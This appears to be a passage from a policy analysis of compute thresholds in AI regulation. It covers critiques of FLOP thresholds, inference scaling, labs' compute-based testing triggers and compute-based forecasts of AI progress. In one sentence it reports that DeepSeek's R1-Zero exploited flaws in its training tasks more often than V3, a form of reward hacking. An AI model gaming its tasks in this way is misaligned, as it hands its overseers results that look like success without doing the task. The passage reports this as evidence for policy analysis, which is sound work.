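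Her main evidence is the rapid improvement of small models. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best daily scores among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39 per cent to about 77 per cent in two years. Developers now train small models on far more text than they used to, so this improvement comes partly from extra compute, which a threshold would count. But in some of her examples, the better model also used less compute. Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, training Falcon took about 3.8×10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Llama.

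Hooker also points out that two models can have the same FLOP count even if only one has had safety training. The Commission's rule for modified models has a similar weakness. A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. DeepSeek used far less than that to turn V3 into R1-Zero, yet R1-Zero exploited flaws in its tasks much more often than V3 did.

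Training compute can also be counted in more than one way. Hooker asks how regulators should treat mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training figure of 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP counts only the 37 billion parameters used for each token. Counting all 671 billion would give 6×10²⁵ and put the model well above the European threshold. The first figure is closer to the work the chips did, but the law has to specify which count applies. Hardware optimisation also complicates the count, though less, because kernels such as FlashAttention perform extra operations to save time.

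Hooker sees advantages in FLOP as a unit. It allows comparisons between different kinds of hardware, and cloud companies could probably estimate it for their customers. She proposes combining FLOP with other measures in a risk index and replacing fixed thresholds with ones that adjust automatically to cover a set percentage of each year's models. A moving threshold would keep up with the leading models, but a developer might not know before training whether its model would be covered. Under SB 53, the officials who review its definitions each year should favour ones that let developers find out early. Hooker's thresholds would also cover the same percentage of models each year, however many were dangerous.

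Hooker's evidence is a strong argument against treating a model below a compute threshold as safe. It is a weaker argument against Heim and Koessler, who want to use compute only to decide which models regulators look at first, because the leading developers still train with so much compute that their models will usually exceed the threshold.

### Compute used after training

Training thresholds don't count the compute a model uses when it answers. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) considers two ways developers might use much more of this compute.

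In Toby Ord's first scenario, developers let finished models reason for much longer. He cites an estimate that using ten times as much inference compute can improve results as much as using 3 to 10 times as much pre-training compute. Four such steps, or 10,000 times as much inference compute, would then improve results as much as about 80 to 10,000 times as much pre-training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, well below every threshold, could perform like one trained with 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP (Ord's example is 10²⁷).

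The cost of extra reasoning limits the danger. If a normal answer costs one cent, an answer with 10,000 times the compute costs $100. Few people could afford to use a model this way all day, and a company with a fixed number of chips could run far fewer copies. But someone who wants help with a weapon may need only a few answers. Ord also notes that with current methods, more reasoning often stops helping after a certain point, although that point has been rising. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

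In the second scenario, developers use the extra inference during training. A model reasons at length about many problems, and the developer trains a new model to reach the same answers without the long reasoning, then repeats the process with the new model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. After 40 days, its network played about as well as a human professional without searching ahead, and far better than any human when it did search. Ord stresses that nobody has shown this working for language models on a similar scale, and that it might stall after a few rounds.

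This compute counts towards the legal thresholds because it is part of training. The European duties are tied to putting a model on the EU market, so Ord is concerned that a company could make large advances internally before outsiders knew much about them. The Commission expects early notice, but this would help only if the company planned to sell the model in Europe. SB 53 and the RAISE Act partly fill this gap by requiring large developers to report on the risks of internal use.

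Ord wants to keep thresholds because the most capable systems will probably still combine heavy training with heavy inference. He suggests adding a second, lower threshold of around 10²⁴ FLOP for models post-trained for long reasoning, though he admits that this would make the rules less clear. He also suggests relying more on tests of ability and allowing generous inference compute for each test. He thinks the EU could do this under its existing law but California could not.

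### When companies decide to test

AI companies have used compute in a similar way in their safety policies, to decide when a model needs new tests. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published that December, included tests after any increase of more than twofold. In 2024, Google DeepMind said it aimed to test after every sixfold increase.

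Effective compute suits this purpose better than a plain FLOP count because it includes software progress, but it makes the schedule depend on the rate of that progress, which nobody knows well. If training compute grows fivefold a year and software progress adds a factor of 3, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and a fourfold trigger is reached about every six months. If software adds a factor of 10, the trigger is reached about every four months.

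Reasoning models make effective compute even harder to estimate. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, so a FLOP count alone would have given OpenAI no reason to test it. To estimate its effective compute, OpenAI would have had to work out how much its methods had improved, largely by measuring what the model could do. That would already have involved much of the testing that the trigger was supposed to prompt.

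Companies have since changed these rules. Anthropic's October 2024 version kept the fourfold trigger but added another for six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. OpenAI's April 2025 version dropped the fixed multiple and covered every new frontier model the company planned to release, along with other systems that substantially advanced what its models could do. The 2023 multiples are a poor guide to what companies do now. A company is also less likely to miscalculate when tests are due if they are required before every major release, but those tests may come too late for a model it has been using internally for months.

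### How forecasts use compute

Compute has also been central to forecasts of when AI will match people at most kinds of work. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on "biological anchors" is the best-known example. It multiplies three quantities that grow over time and looks for the year when

spending × operations per dollar × software efficiency ≥ R,

where R is the number of operations needed to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Hardware enters through operations per dollar and software through the efficiency factor, and both follow smooth trends. Cotra assumed that each would double about every two to three years. Chips have since improved somewhat faster than that, and software much faster. At 3 times a year, software efficiency doubles in less than eight months.

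The table shows how long effective compute would take to grow by various amounts. In the first two columns of results, training compute keeps growing fivefold a year. In the last two, spending stays constant and training compute grows only because chips improve.

| Growth needed | Compute 5× a year, software 3× | Compute 5× a year, software 10× | Constant spending, software 3× | Constant spending, software 10× |
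|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 2.6 years | 1.8 years | 4.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 1 million times | 5.1 years | 3.5 years | 9.2 years | 5.1 years |
| 1 billion times | 7.7 years | 5.3 years | 13.8 years | 7.7 years |

Uncertainty about chips matters little here, and much less than whether companies can keep raising their spending. With constant spending and software progress at 3 times a year, going from one end of Epoch AI's 36 to 66 per cent range to the other changes the 4.6-year figure by about seven months. The last two columns may be too optimistic, because some algorithmic gains appear only as training runs get larger, so software progress would also slow if spending stopped growing.

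The growth needed is the least certain input. Cotra's anchors for R ranged from about 10²⁴ FLOP, her estimate of the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood, to about 10⁴¹, an estimate for all of evolution. Even a much narrower range, from a thousandfold to a billionfold, moves the date by 3.5 to 9 years. Measuring chips or software cannot narrow that range, because it depends on how much training the abilities need.

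Forecasts of what happens after AI systems take over AI research depend instead on what Epoch AI calls the returns to software research. This quantity, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, and doubling software efficiency lets twice as many AI systems work, then each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Progress therefore speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

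If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings take about 14 months with r = 1.4 and more than 13 years with r = 0.7. Epoch AI reports that published estimates of r are very uncertain, with some above 1 and some below. It also cites Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's point that these estimates assume software improves only threefold a year, so faster progress would mean a higher r and make an explosion more likely. But the calculation of doubling times leaves out the possibility that better algorithms help only with more chips, which would slow the researchers down.
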